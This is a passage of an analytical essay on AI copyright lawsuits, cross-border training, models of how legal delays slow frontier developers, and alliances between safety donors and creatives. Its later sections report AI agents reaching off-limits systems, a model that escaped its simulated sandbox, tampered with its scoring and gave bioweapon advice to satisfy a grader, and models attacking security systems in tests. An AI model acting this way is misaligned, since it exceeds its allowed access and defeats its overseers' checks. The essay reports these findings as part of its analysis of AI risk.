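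If the Court follows Szpunar's advice to set the training questions aside, it will not need to decide whether EU copyright law can apply to training abroad. It could still rule on answers given to users in Europe. Szpunar thinks EU law can regulate those answers without violating the territorial principle, so moving a data center would not protect Google from this kind of claim.

### How European law could reach foreign training

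A government can make compliance a condition of selling to its residents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training content, according to Hannes Snellman's guide to the rules. Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to models trained outside the EU. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality, can a fix* (2025) says this is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training where copyright is weaker.

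Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that copyright law regulates training in the place where it happens, while the AI Act regulates any model available to users in the EU. It is unclear how the two fit together. If training in Japan does not infringe EU copyright, a developer could argue that it has already complied. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) concludes that policymakers need new ideas if they want EU copyright law to cover training outside the EU.

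A defender of the AI Act could reply that the EU could require developers to respect opt-outs before selling a model in Europe, without treating the foreign copying as infringement. Similarly, the EU can require foreign toys to meet its safety standards without regulating foreign toy factories. This reading of the act seems workable, although a recital cannot create a duty that the act's binding articles do not support.

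The European Commission enforces these duties. It can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Alder could complain to the Commission, but the act would not entitle it to damages for copying that took place in Japan.

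The threat of losing the European market is most effective when developers can comply with little loss of model quality. Suppose a developer earns $13 billion of its $65 billion revenue in the EU. If it can respect European opt-outs with almost no loss of quality, it will probably train one compliant model for the whole world. If the EU required a license for every text and this made the model much worse, the developer might give up the $13 billion or build a weaker model for Europe. Either way, it would continue developing its most capable model without the restriction.

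The other way to bring a claim over a model trained abroad is to treat the model itself as a copy. Suppose a developer trained a model in Japan and the model memorized some of Alder's books. If the developer then stored the weights on a server in Germany, Alder could cite the Munich ruling to argue that the developer had made a new copy of the books there, regardless of where it trained the model.

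But this argument covers only works that the model has memorized. If Alder could show that the model had memorized 200 of its 40,000 books, it would have a claim over those 200 but would need another argument for the rest. The developer could also keep the weights outside the EU and send European users only the model's answers. Alder might then have a claim over answers that repeated its books but not over the stored model.

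The Munich and London courts reached different conclusions about whether a model is a copy, partly because the facts differed. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics, whereas the High Court found that the weights of Stability's model did not store Getty's images. A country could follow both rulings and treat one model as an infringing copy and another as lawful, even if both developers trained on protected works without permission.

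### Whether developers have moved

Developers have responded to European privacy rules by delaying or withholding products. In 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a Llama model that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. EU users had fewer products, but both companies continued to develop their models.

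Meta and X also changed their training on European users' posts under pressure from the Irish regulator. Moving the servers would not have helped them, because the GDPR covers data processing connected with a company's EU office wherever it takes place. Privacy law is therefore harder than copyright to avoid by moving, at least for a company with an office or customers in Europe.

Japan also offers a rough test of how much permissive copyright law attracts developers. It has had one of the broadest copyright exceptions for AI training since 2019, but the leading developers are still in the United States and China. Access to chips, electricity, investors and experienced staff probably matters more. The test is weak, though, because US developers could train at home while courts considered fair use, so they had little reason to move.

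Developers rarely explain why they chose a training site, and a company that quietly decided not to build in the UK would leave little public evidence. The lack of known moves shows that legal pressure has not yet caused an obvious exodus, but developers might still move training abroad if a major country prohibited most training without licenses.

A developer would be most likely to move its training abroad if a rule threatened to slow it down considerably. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, and moving would raise that cost by 5 percent, or $500 million. It would rather stay and pay $210 million a year for licenses, the higher of the earlier estimates for OpenAI's news deals. But if a court prohibited the training and owners refused to sell licenses at any reasonable price, moving could be worth the extra $500 million.

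The lead could also shift to companies outside Europe without any developer moving. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in *Like Company* could push Europe toward licensed AI services run by non-European multinationals. European startups would then fall behind, even if the total amount of training worldwide hardly changed.

### The claim that China would win

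In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost fair use. The Justice Department later made a similar national security argument in support of OpenAI. Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that Google says the EU's data-mining exceptions are vital for Europe's competitiveness. These arguments all favor the companies' financial interests, but they could still be correct.

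OpenAI's warning depends on American developers losing access to important data. So far, they have mostly lost the right to obtain it from pirated sources. At 100,000 words each, the seven million pirated copies in the Anthropic case would contain almost 900 billion tokens, or about 6 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. American developers can buy many of the same books, and they would still have other substitutes if a court rejected fair use for training.

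The warning also overstates how free Chinese developers are. Chinese rules require lawful data sources, and Chinese copyright owners have won cases against AI services. But none of those cases produced anything like Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A Chinese developer probably faces less copyright risk than an American one, particularly if the copyright owner is a foreign publisher with little influence in China.

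US export controls have also made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain the most advanced chips. If a Chinese developer lacks the computing power to use all the text it already has, access to more books will help it less than OpenAI's warning implies.

The argument would be much stronger if American courts required permission for every protected text and licenses covered only a small part of the web. US developers might then face something like the 90 percent cut in data, while Chinese developers kept training on almost everything. This would happen only if appeals courts rejected fair use broadly and Congress let their decisions stand. The Chinese developers' advantage would also last only until American companies found substitutes or moved their training abroad.

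### How much a rival limits the delay

Even a long delay for the leading developer might not postpone a dangerous capability by much. Suppose the leader would reach the capability at time T, and its closest unrestricted rival would reach it g months later. A legal rule delays the leader by d months. The leader now arrives at T + d and the rival at T + g, so the delay in the capability's first arrival is:

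min(d, g)

The expression equals the smaller of d, the delay the rule imposes on the leader, and g, the leader's head start over the rival. If the head start is four months and the rule delays the leader by two, the capability arrives two months later and the leader still gets there first. If the rule delays the leader by twelve months, the capability arrives only four months later, because the rival develops it eight months before the leader does.

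Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. This estimate is a useful illustration of g but an imperfect measure of it, because some open models come from American or European companies that the same rule might bind. It also compares only released models. If the leader tests a model privately for two months before releasing it and the rival releases its own immediately, the real gap is six months.

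The formula assumes that the rival would eventually reach the same capability and that the rule does not change the rival's speed. If investors, engineers or chips move from the leader to the rival, the rival may reach the capability sooner. A one-month gain would reduce the maximum delay from four months to three. If the rival gained more than four months, the capability would arrive earlier than it would have without the rule.

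Learning from the leader has the opposite effect. A rival can train on answers from the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*, or copy methods that the leader publishes. If the leader's models come out later, the rival has to wait for them or do more of the work itself. Let s be the share of the leader's delay that also affects the rival. The rival then arrives at T + g + sd, and the delay in first arrival becomes:

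min(d, g + sd)

With a four-month gap, the results are:

| Delay to the leader | Rival learns nothing (s = 0) | Half the delay affects the rival (s = 0.5) | The whole delay affects the rival (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 16 months | 24 months |

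If a leader with a four-month lead is delayed by twelve months, it stays ahead only if more than two-thirds of the delay passes to the rival. A rival that appears to be only four months behind may therefore be a weaker threat than it looks, because if it depends heavily on the leader's models, it might need much longer to reach the next capability alone. Nobody has a reliable estimate of s, the share of the delay that passes on, for the leading open developers, and it could differ between capabilities. For example, copying a chatbot's writing style is probably easier than learning to build a new kind of research agent from that agent's published answers.

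The value of d is also very uncertain. If a developer lost 90 percent of its text, the original scaling constants call for a model nearly a hundred times as large, which would take about ten times as much compute to train as before. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the developer would reach that level in roughly 17 months. The refitted constants call for a model eight times as large, which would take about 20 percent less compute to train than before, so the developer might not need to wait for more chips at all.

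If the leading developer were delayed by the estimated 17 months, an independent rival four months behind would limit the overall delay to four months. If the rival were delayed half as long as the leader, the limit would rise to 12.5 months. The extent to which a delay to one developer also delays others can therefore matter as much as the amount of data the law removes.

A rule could also slow the leader's progress continuously. Suppose it reduces the leader's speed to 80 percent of normal, while a rival four months behind continues at full speed. A capability that would have taken the leader 8 months now takes 10, and the leader still reaches it first. If a capability would have taken the leader 16 months, both developers reach it in month 20. The rival reaches any later capability first, four months after the leader would have reached it without the rule.

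The more developers a rule covers, the longer it can delay a capability. Suppose the closest rival is four months behind the leader and the next is ten months behind. If a rule delays both the leader and the closest rival by twelve months, the third developer gets there first and the capability arrives ten months late, compared with four if the rule covered only the leader. A condition on access to a large market could cover all three if they wanted customers there, but a developer that did not need those customers, such as one with military funding, could ignore it.

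## The case for an alliance with artists, workers and privacy groups

If legal claims can slow the leading developers even a little, people who fear an AI catastrophe have a reason to help the claimants. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen proposed that donors who worry about human extinction fund lawsuits by artists, writers and data workers, whatever the claimants' own reasons for suing. Ellen had helped start AI Safety Camp, a program that hosts research projects on AI risk.

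### Ellen's proposal

Ellen argued in his funding appeal on Manifund that court injunctions can restrict companies without new laws or international cooperation. Passing an AI law might take years, but copyright, privacy and employment laws already exist and only need to be enforced. He planned to start with data, then move on to dangerous uses of AI and the environmental damage from computing.

Ellen also thought companies would find lawsuits harder to weaken than new regulation. When a government writes risk-based rules, the companies help define the risk. In court, he wrote, a company can only try not to lose. This underestimates what companies can do. Anthropic paid to end the authors' case, OpenAI has the Justice Department on its side, and European governments are trying to loosen data protection law.

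His remaining argument concerned two groups of AI critics who often dislike each other. People in *AI ethics* mostly work on present harms, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, while people in *AI safety* mostly work on preventing a catastrophe. Ellen reported that ethics researchers resented how much money the safety community had and how little of it went to people AI was already hurting. He expected unconditional funding for creatives to ease that resentment. But such funding can't guarantee a slowdown, because the donor would have to accept the artists' decision if they chose to settle.

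### The comparison with coal plants

Ellen compared his plan with the Sierra Club's campaign against coal power in the United States. The environmental group sued one plant after another over whatever violations it could find. He said this kept coal from expanding under the Trump administration while Congress argued about the climate.

One of his supporters suggested a closer comparison. An environmental group opposes a new coal plant because of its emissions. Residents oppose it because it would spoil their view, and they have noticed that the builder lacks planning permission. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the residents but not the environmentalists. The group should still help the residents, because new sites are hard to find and the project may collapse.

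Text is much easier to replace than a building site, and a developer can usually keep training during a lawsuit. The Sierra Club also brought its own cases and wanted the plants closed. Under Ellen's plan, the donors would depend on plaintiffs who might have goals different from their own.

### What became of the plan

Ellen asked for $40,000 to cover six months of his pay. With more money, he hoped to support Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer, and to pay for research into a European copyright case and a class action by data workers. He had already helped organize a meeting in Brussels on possible cases and spoken with the Authors Guild and the Concept Art Association, among others.

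The transaction record on Ellen's Manifund page lists many donations to AI Safety Camp but none to the lawsuit project. Money may have come from elsewhere, since one supporter offered him $500 outside the platform and he hoped for larger private donations. Trupia's suit later stalled, according to *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*, a list Ellen compiled. Ellen now coordinates AI Safety Camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI. The camp had about five of these in both 2024 and 2025, roughly a sixth of its total.

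The lawsuits multiplied anyway, so authors and publishers evidently did not need AI safety donors to sue. In September 2023 Ellen counted six class actions by creatives in the United States. By mid-September 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), which the blog keeps updating, included 51 US copyright suits of all kinds and 24 in other countries.

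In *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, Ellen then suggested a cheaper way to help claimants. He noted that the authors who sued had a much stronger case because they could show that Anthropic had copied their books, and he urged readers who wanted more lawsuits to campaign for the disclosure of training data.

He and his collaborators were promoting a standard called *MILD* (minimal item-level documentation). A developer would publish a list of every item in its training data, but not the data itself. Each entry would include a record of how the developer got the item and a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the file that works like a fingerprint. Alder Press, the invented publisher, could compute the hashes of its 40,000 books and search the list for matches. A hash changes if the file differs by a single character, so Alder would probably also need the other details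 that the standard lists, such as the title and web address.

The EU's template of July 2025 asks for a public summary of the training data, which is weaker than item-by-item disclosure. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) criticizes the template. Open Future had worked with the Mozilla Foundation for months to show what a more useful one would contain. Item-by-item disclosure would have made it easier for copyright owners to prove copying, but a developer that had bought its books could have complied and kept training on them.

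### A model of divided movements

Ellen's plan assumed that people with different complaints about AI gain by joining forces. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for this. It models a conflict between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people and an opposing movement that wants no such restrictions. The first consists of m equal groups and the second of n equal groups. The number s is the second movement's total strength divided by the first's, so s = 2 means the second movement has twice the resources.

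The movements fight a series of battles, each between one group from either side. A group's chance of winning a battle is its share of the two groups' combined strength. For the movement against replacement, this chance is:

p = (1/m)/(1/m + s/n) = 1/(1 + sm/n)

That movement wins the conflict once its victories outnumber its defeats by n. It loses if its defeats outnumber its victories by m first. Its overall chance of winning is:

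q = (1 − (sm/n)^m)/(1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

When sm = n, this formula gives zero divided by zero, and the answer is m/(m + n) instead. With s = 2, the results are:

| Groups against AI replacement (m) | Chance of winning one battle, n = 10 | Chance of winning the conflict, n = 10 | Chance of winning the conflict, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
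| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Against ten groups on the AI side, a single united group wins about 80 percent of the time. Split into five groups, it wins a third of the time, and split into ten, it almost never wins. With five groups, each is as strong as one of the ten opponents, so every battle is even, but the AI side can survive twice as many defeats.

Two groups do slightly better than one, because a single group loses the whole conflict if it loses the first battle. With ten opposing groups, complete unity is best only when s is above about 2.5. Park and Tegmark prove their result for sufficiently large s and assume that the AI side is that strong.

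Unity helps because the battles are set up so that groups fight one at a time, which means a divided movement never uses its full strength, and so that a merged movement loses no strength to internal disagreements. The 80 percent chance also depends on the AI side staying divided into ten groups. If it unites too, the chance falls to a third, as the last column shows.

Unlike these battles, lawsuits by a newspaper in New York and a songwriter in California can proceed at the same time without using up each other's strength. One favorable ruling can help both, and if the newspaper loses, the songwriter can still go to trial. Park and Tegmark did not estimate m, n or s from real lawsuits. They support the model with examples chosen because they fit it, such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign and the plastics industry's promotion of recycling. The model explains how division could hurt a movement,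 but it isn't evidence that artists would win more cases with AI safety donors behind them.

A second part of the model asks when a group would agree to unite. Joining costs c immediately, victory brings a benefit b every year, and r measures how much less the group cares about later years. A group joins if:

(q(united) − q(divided)) × b/(e^r − 1) > c

Suppose victory would bring a musicians' union $1 million a year and the union's discount rate, r, is 0.1. Uniting five groups into one raises the probability of victory, q, by about 0.47, so the union would pay up to $4.4 million to join. If r were 1, it would pay up to about $270,000. Park and Tegmark conclude that members tend to wait and see if they are short-sighted or think the AI side is certain to win or certain to lose.

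The model assumes that nobody can settle. If an AI company offered the union a guaranteed $900,000 a year, the union would do better to accept than to hold out for an 80 percent chance of $1 million a year, even if joining the alliance cost nothing.

### When the claimants settle

Critics of Ellen's plan objected that many creatives would be happy with royalties, which do nothing about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a donor gives Alder $500,000 to sue a developer, hoping for an order against training. The developer offers $3,000 a book, about the rate in the Anthropic settlement, or $120 million in total. Alder will surely take the money. The donor can't stop it, because the client, not the funder, decides whether to settle.

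Ellen replied that the creatives he spoke with wanted more than money. They wanted companies to ask for their consent, and they did not want large models to reproduce their work. He thought this matched, in practice, what AI safety people wanted.

The music industry's settlements suggest that the match of interests is temporary. Universal sued Udio, which makes a music generator, for training on its recordings. They settled in October 2025, and according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of October 26, 2025* (2025), Udio agreed to license Universal's catalog and develop a new AI music platform with artists who authorize the use of their work. Because Udio can still build another model under these terms, the settlement suggests that consent can end a dispute as easily as payment can, without slowing AI development.

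A settlement can turn a claimant into a supporter of faster growth. Publishers that receive a share of AI revenue, as the Internet Licensing Collective arranges for its members, earn more when AI companies sell more. Donors who wanted to avoid this could look for plaintiffs who refuse to license at any price. Such plaintiffs would also have a better chance of winning an injunction, but there are probably few of them, and they may own little text that matters to a frontier developer.

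One critic liked the lawsuits but thought that only an indefinite global pause would satisfy both creatives and people worried about extinction. He offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within 6 to 12 months. Ellen answered that a worldwide agreement would take even longer, since the nuclear nonproliferation treaty took from 1946 to 1968. The critic was right that the courts are slow. Even the authors' relatively fast suit against Anthropic took 23 months to reach final approval of a settlement. But governments have not agreed to a pause in that time either, so the delay doesn't show that his money would have achieved more elsewhere.

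### Bad precedents, goodwill and honesty

Ellen warned in his own appeal that a judge might dismiss a poorly prepared case and set a precedent that hurts later claimants. He said that artists suing over Stable Diffusion had made technical mistakes, such as describing its images as mosaics. He wanted to prepare a European case slowly. He argued that European courts generally don't create binding precedents the way American courts do, although judges still look at earlier decisions.

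He also thought European law was much more favorable to creatives because it made commercial data mining illegal. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion suggests otherwise, and the Munich ruling against OpenAI concerned only lyrics that its models had memorized.

Outside money might help claimants gather evidence. The authors who lost to Meta lacked evidence of market dilution, which a donor could have paid economists to look for. Other claimants can still use the argument, and music publishers are now using it against Anthropic. Dozens of suits are already under way, so a donor would probably help claimants more by improving the evidence in one of them than by starting another.

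Other critics worried about alienating AI company employees who take catastrophic risk seriously. A suit these employees regard as a nuisance could convince them that outside safety advocates are acting in bad faith. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had helped the companies grow without giving anyone the power to restrain them. He believed the companies had needed the safety community's money, recruits and intellectual support when they were small, but no longer did. A Manifund commenter using the name J C doubted that this dependence had ever given the community much leverage, and thought good relations had earned safety advocates trust and some direct influence over decisions.

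Neither of them could show what the friendly approach had prevented, so the harm from losing it is hard to estimate. The harm also depends on who appears to be suing. Employees are unlikely to blame safety researchers for a case that novelists bring and pay for themselves, but they may well blame an AI safety fund that pays for one.

The fund could avoid this by keeping its support secret, but that would make it harder to call the alliance honest. J C asked Ellen whether he really thought copyright infringement and the environmental impact of computing were the "real" risks. A donor deceives authors if she tells them she wants them to get a fair price while privately hoping that no license is ever possible. If the developer found out, it could also tell the judge that the case was never about the books.

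Donors can be honest without sharing the claimants' aims, as long as they state their own. The environmental group in the coal example can tell the residents that it cares about emissions and still pay for their lawyer. Ellen was mostly open about his aims. He said he wanted to restrict AI because he thought nobody could control it, and he also believed creatives deserved protection. But he kept the details of possible cases confidential so the companies could not prepare a defense.

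Matthew Barnett objects that limits on data are badly targeted. Donors don't answer this objection by being open about their reasons, because they could be honest and still be wrong about the limits' effect.

### Alliances in practice

The clearest alliances of 2025 and 2026 are between groups that want something for their own members, such as the Hollywood unions and the news publishers they supported with briefs. In Europe, groups representing composers, songwriters and musicians signed an open letter about generative AI. Complete Music Update's *EU AI Act can only provide a temporary fix* reports their complaints that companies were exploiting the EU's data-mining exception and that the current rules failed to protect creative workers.

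Artists have also raised their own money. *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* (Combrinck, 2025) reports that the Concept Art Association crowdfunded more than $270,000 to hire a lobbyist in Washington, nearly seven times what Ellen requested for his own pay. Foundations have contributed larger sums for related causes. European AI & Society Fund's *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone* describes an effort to raise €10 million for experts and advocates to counter corporate lobbying on AI. The fund's stated concerns are injustice, the climate, democracy and human rights, so it could support some of the same organizations as Ellen without sharing his fear of extinction.

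Privacy groups may oppose copyright claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organization, intervened in AI copyright appeals in 2025 to defend fair use. It considers training on copyrighted works almost certainly lawful and fears that the suits will leave AI in the hands of a few companies. An alliance of artists, workers and privacy groups would therefore have to avoid copyright or proceed without some of its likely members.

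A plaintiff who shares the donors' aims would avoid much of the problem with settlement. *Litigate for Impact* seeks funding for a private lawsuit whose plaintiff wants to hold the head of an AI company accountable, partly to benefit AI safety. The lawyer has agreed to work for a share of any damages, but the plaintiff must still cover other expenses and finds the case exhausting. Because the lawyer gets paid only if the case brings in money, a good settlement offer would still put the plaintiff under pressure to accept.

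Lawyers who work this way already have a strong reason to take on copyright cases with billions of dollars at stake, but much less reason to seek an order that restricts training and pays nothing. Donors who want slower development could make the most difference by funding cases that seek such orders, particularly in Europe, where Ellen noted that class actions were new and open only to consumers. The donors would have to find claimants who wanted the order more than the money.

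## Whether slower access to data lowers catastrophic risk

Even if donors found a claimant who wanted a court order more than money, and courts made every leading developer train on less text, the risk of catastrophe would fall only if the order slowed dangerous work more than safety work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI among the severe risks that could emerge, and notes that researchers disagree about how likely they are. Removing novels and newspapers from a dataset has no obvious connection to any of these risks. OpenAI and Anthropic did interrupt frontier training in 2026, but because their own AI agents had reached computer systems that were supposed to be off limits.

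### What a delay could buy

Grace makes the general case for delay. A one-year delay gives people who work on AI safety and policy another year to produce results. It also gives everyone else a year, or eight billion person-years in total, and only a tiny part of that has to be useful. Relations between countries may improve enough for an agreement that is impossible today. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020, and people might then support a longer delay.

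She also lists reasons why speed might be safer, but thinks they could support either speed or delay. Safety researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so a month of delay could be more useful later than it is now. If a leading developer can delay for only a few months before a rival overtakes it, it might do best to save those months until its models become dangerous. A company can choose when to delay, but the timing of a lawsuit depends on when authors discover that somebody copied their books and when the case is ready for a ruling. A lawsuit can therefore easily use up the delay at the wrong time.

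The effect on safety research matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose a dangerous capability is 20 months away and researchers need 22 months to learn how to control it. A data rule makes the capability take 25 percent longer, so it arrives after 25 months. If safety research takes 10 percent longer, it finishes in time, after about 24 months. If it also takes 25 percent longer, it finishes after 27.5 months, so slowing both by the same percentage widens the gap from two months to two and a half.

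### Barnett's argument

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett accepted that delay would be good if nothing else changed. But developers combine compute, data and algorithms, so a rule about one of them changes the mix, which affects what kind of AI they build and how easy it is to align. He therefore wanted rules that slow the dangerous kinds relative to the safe ones, an aim called *differential technological development*. Artists who want to protect their income have no reason to design rules this way, so their rules would have this effect only by coincidence.

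His example was a US copyright law that left commercial developers with little except public domain text. A model trained on it might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Alignment researchers might also need some modern dataset that the law put out of reach. The first worry seems exaggerated, since the openly licensed text used to train the Comma models includes recent research papers and program code. The second is harder to dismiss because nobody can say in advance which dataset researchers will need.

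Barnett also feared that a bad rule would become entrenched and prevent a better one. Data protection in Europe suggests otherwise, because governments there are already trying to loosen the rules for AI training. Copyright licensing might last longer, since publishers who earn money from it would defend it.

In response to the objection that these rules are poorly targeted, Grace argues that regulators who misunderstand a technology still slow it down all the time, usually by accident, because obstructing it takes much less understanding than making it work well. This argument is convincing for rules that affect a whole industry, but less so for a rule that developers can satisfy by buying used books.

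Several people who replied to Barnett's *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* doubted that data limits would harm alignment much. One argued that the useful data is things like scores and direct feedback, most of which isn't public anyway. Another wrote that a data rule should be judged by how much it hinders alignment research compared with risky research, and asked for a concrete story in which alignment research suffers more. A supporter of Barnett offered something close to one, arguing that the best hopes for alignment begin with models that imitate people. He thought less human writing would give these models a weaker grasp of human values, and the people whose writing was missing would have no influence on those values.

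Another commenter objected that Barnett had exaggerated what artists want, since most asked only for consent or payment. The commenter had heard no calls to ban the scraping of ordinary text. If that is right, Barnett had less reason to fear the artists, but their demands would also do less to slow AI development.

In the most careful reply, a commenter argues that the effect of a limit on data and compute depends on where it is set. Suppose the best possible algorithms could produce a very powerful but unsafe AI with 10 units of data and compute, while a safe version would need 15. Today's cruder methods might produce a similarly powerful AI by brute force with 40 units, and it would probably be unsafe. A limit of 20 rules out brute force but allows the safe version. A limit of 12 allows only the unsafe one. A limit of 5 prevents all three and allows more time, but if governments then raise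 it gradually, it has to pass through the range between 10 and 15, where only the unsafe version is possible. The commenter was unsure where the real thresholds lie, and even whether they come in this order. A court deciding a copyright case would not be trying to identify them.

Barnett made an exception for very short timelines. He thought that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, helping friendly groups pass poorly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible." That five-year period ends in December 2027. He was somewhat more optimistic about the time left and expected later chances to regulate AI to prevent extinction. His expectation has partly come true, because AI companies now discuss direct brakes openly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across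 the industry, but did not establish one.

### When the end of a restriction would cause a jump

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the usual worry about overhang with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can use several years of improvements at once. AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies and found none. In a later discussion of the paper, land speed records came up as a partial case, and the US navy between the world wars as something that might look similar.

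A general pause might cause less of a jump than this scenario suggests. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chip research, chip factories and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. Developers would still face these bottlenecks after the pause. A commenter replied that chips would improve regardless. If three new generations came out during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. But without a pause, training compute would have risen 125-fold over those three years at the usual fivefold annual growth, so better chips would not make up the difference unless spending also jumped.

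A ban on data is worse than a general pause. The essay concedes that a sharp spike would be less surprising if a pause held back a single input while everything else continued, and a copyright ruling would hold back only data. Developers would keep buying chips to serve customers and to train models in other ways.

The scaling law refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how far a developer's loss could drop when a limit on training data ends. Suppose a developer starts with enough compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, can divide its compute between model size and text however it likes, and has five times as much compute each year. With unlimited text, its lowest possible loss falls from 1.920 to 1.875 in two years. If a rule limits it to 1.5 trillion tokens, it can use the extra compute only to build bigger models, and its loss after two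 years is 1.902. When the rule ends, a single new training run lowers the loss from 1.902 to 1.875, which is about 60 percent of the improvement that would otherwise have been spread over two years.

If the rule had allowed 12 trillion tokens, the jump at the end would have been only about 0.001. A data rule can therefore cause a large jump only if it had been slowing development substantially, and a rule that developers can easily work around causes neither a delay nor a jump. The example leaves out synthetic data and repeated text, which would shrink both the delay and the jump.

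The effect on risk depends largely on how the restriction ends. An appeals court can reverse a ruling in a day, and developers that kept their datasets could start training at once. A new statute usually gives notice, so they could prepare a large run for the day it took effect. Licensing releases text gradually as each owner agrees. This is the safest of the three for overhang, although under the threshold model a gradual release looks more dangerous than a sudden one.

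AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a developer would fully catch up after a pause. Impressive systems attract more researchers, who build the next systems sooner, and a pause interrupts this cycle. Frightening systems can slow progress by provoking regulation, but the essay concludes that the cycle speeds it up on balance. It also considers how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of none followed by the same progress all at once. In the second case, people have the same amount of time, but only with older models, and then have to test a far stronger one without having seen the steps in between.

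### Whether scarce text leads to riskier systems

In forum discussions of copyright suits in 2022, some people worried that data limits would push companies toward a more dangerous way of training AI. Models that learn by predicting text seemed fairly harmless to them, and less dangerous than agents trained by reinforcement learning to achieve goals. Because these agents need much less copyrighted text, developers might build more of them if text became scarce.

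Developers have moved toward reinforcement learning since then, but not because courts restricted their access to text. Two US judges approved of training on books during the same period. Reinforcement learning works well and developers would have adopted it anyway, so a data rule could at most have sped up the shift.

The worry about the method itself looks better founded than it did in 2022. Fortune (2026) reports that after their agents reached outside systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem. An *environment* consists of a practice task, the tools a model may use, and the program that scores the model's work. If the scoring is flawed, a model can earn a high score by cheating (*reward hacking*), and it may learn to cheat elsewhere too.

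Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 of its real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. It then gave the model cybersecurity tasks in which another language model simulated the computer systems. The model tended to break out of its simulated *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attack other simulated systems. In further tests, it would tamper with its own scoring and give advice on making bioweapons when that satisfied a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved far better in the cybersecurity tasks.

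The experiment compares flawed environments with better ones, not reinforcement learning with learning from text, and Anthropic does not think cheating explains every incident. Still, some of the company's other findings suggest that a shortage of text could make things worse. By spring 2026 its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and in an April review it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. A developer that lost part of its text and tried to compensate with more environments would be under pressure to produce them even faster.

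Training text can also help with alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that changes to pretraining, along with more careful grading during reinforcement learning, helped improve the behavior of Astra, a model released that September. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from pretraining, or whether the text involved belonged to potential litigants.

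### Legal exposure and secrecy

Publishing a list of its training data makes a developer easier to sue, which gives it a reason to keep the list secret. If the list included Alder Press's books, Alder could use it to prove the copying and wouldn't have to find other evidence. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy that would remain even without lawsuits.

Secrecy about training data makes dangerous abilities harder to measure. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned about *contamination*, where a model may have seen the test material during training and could be remembering answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. It is much harder for an outside evaluator who doesn't know what a model trained on to tell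 whether a high score shows skill or memory. New test questions reduce the problem but take time to write.

Lawsuits also make information public. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's pirated library comes from Judge Alsup's order, and Anthropic had no apparent plan to publish that information. But a court case reveals the facts the claimant needs to prove, usually years after the training. Alder's lawyers would want to know which books the developer copied and where it got them, but would have little interest in whether the dataset contained laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses.

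Fear of copyright claims has not stopped companies from disclosing other problems with training. Anthropic disclosed that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, which could teach the model to hide what it is doing. It also said that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. These disclosures gave book publishers no grounds to sue, and they matter more for the risk of losing control of AI than a list of the novels used in training would.

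### Outside safety researchers

Data limits could hurt outside safety researchers. Some train small models to find out how particular text affects behavior, and a university would struggle to pay a legal bill that a large developer could pay in a few days. Others study models whose weights are public, and lawsuits could discourage companies from releasing them.

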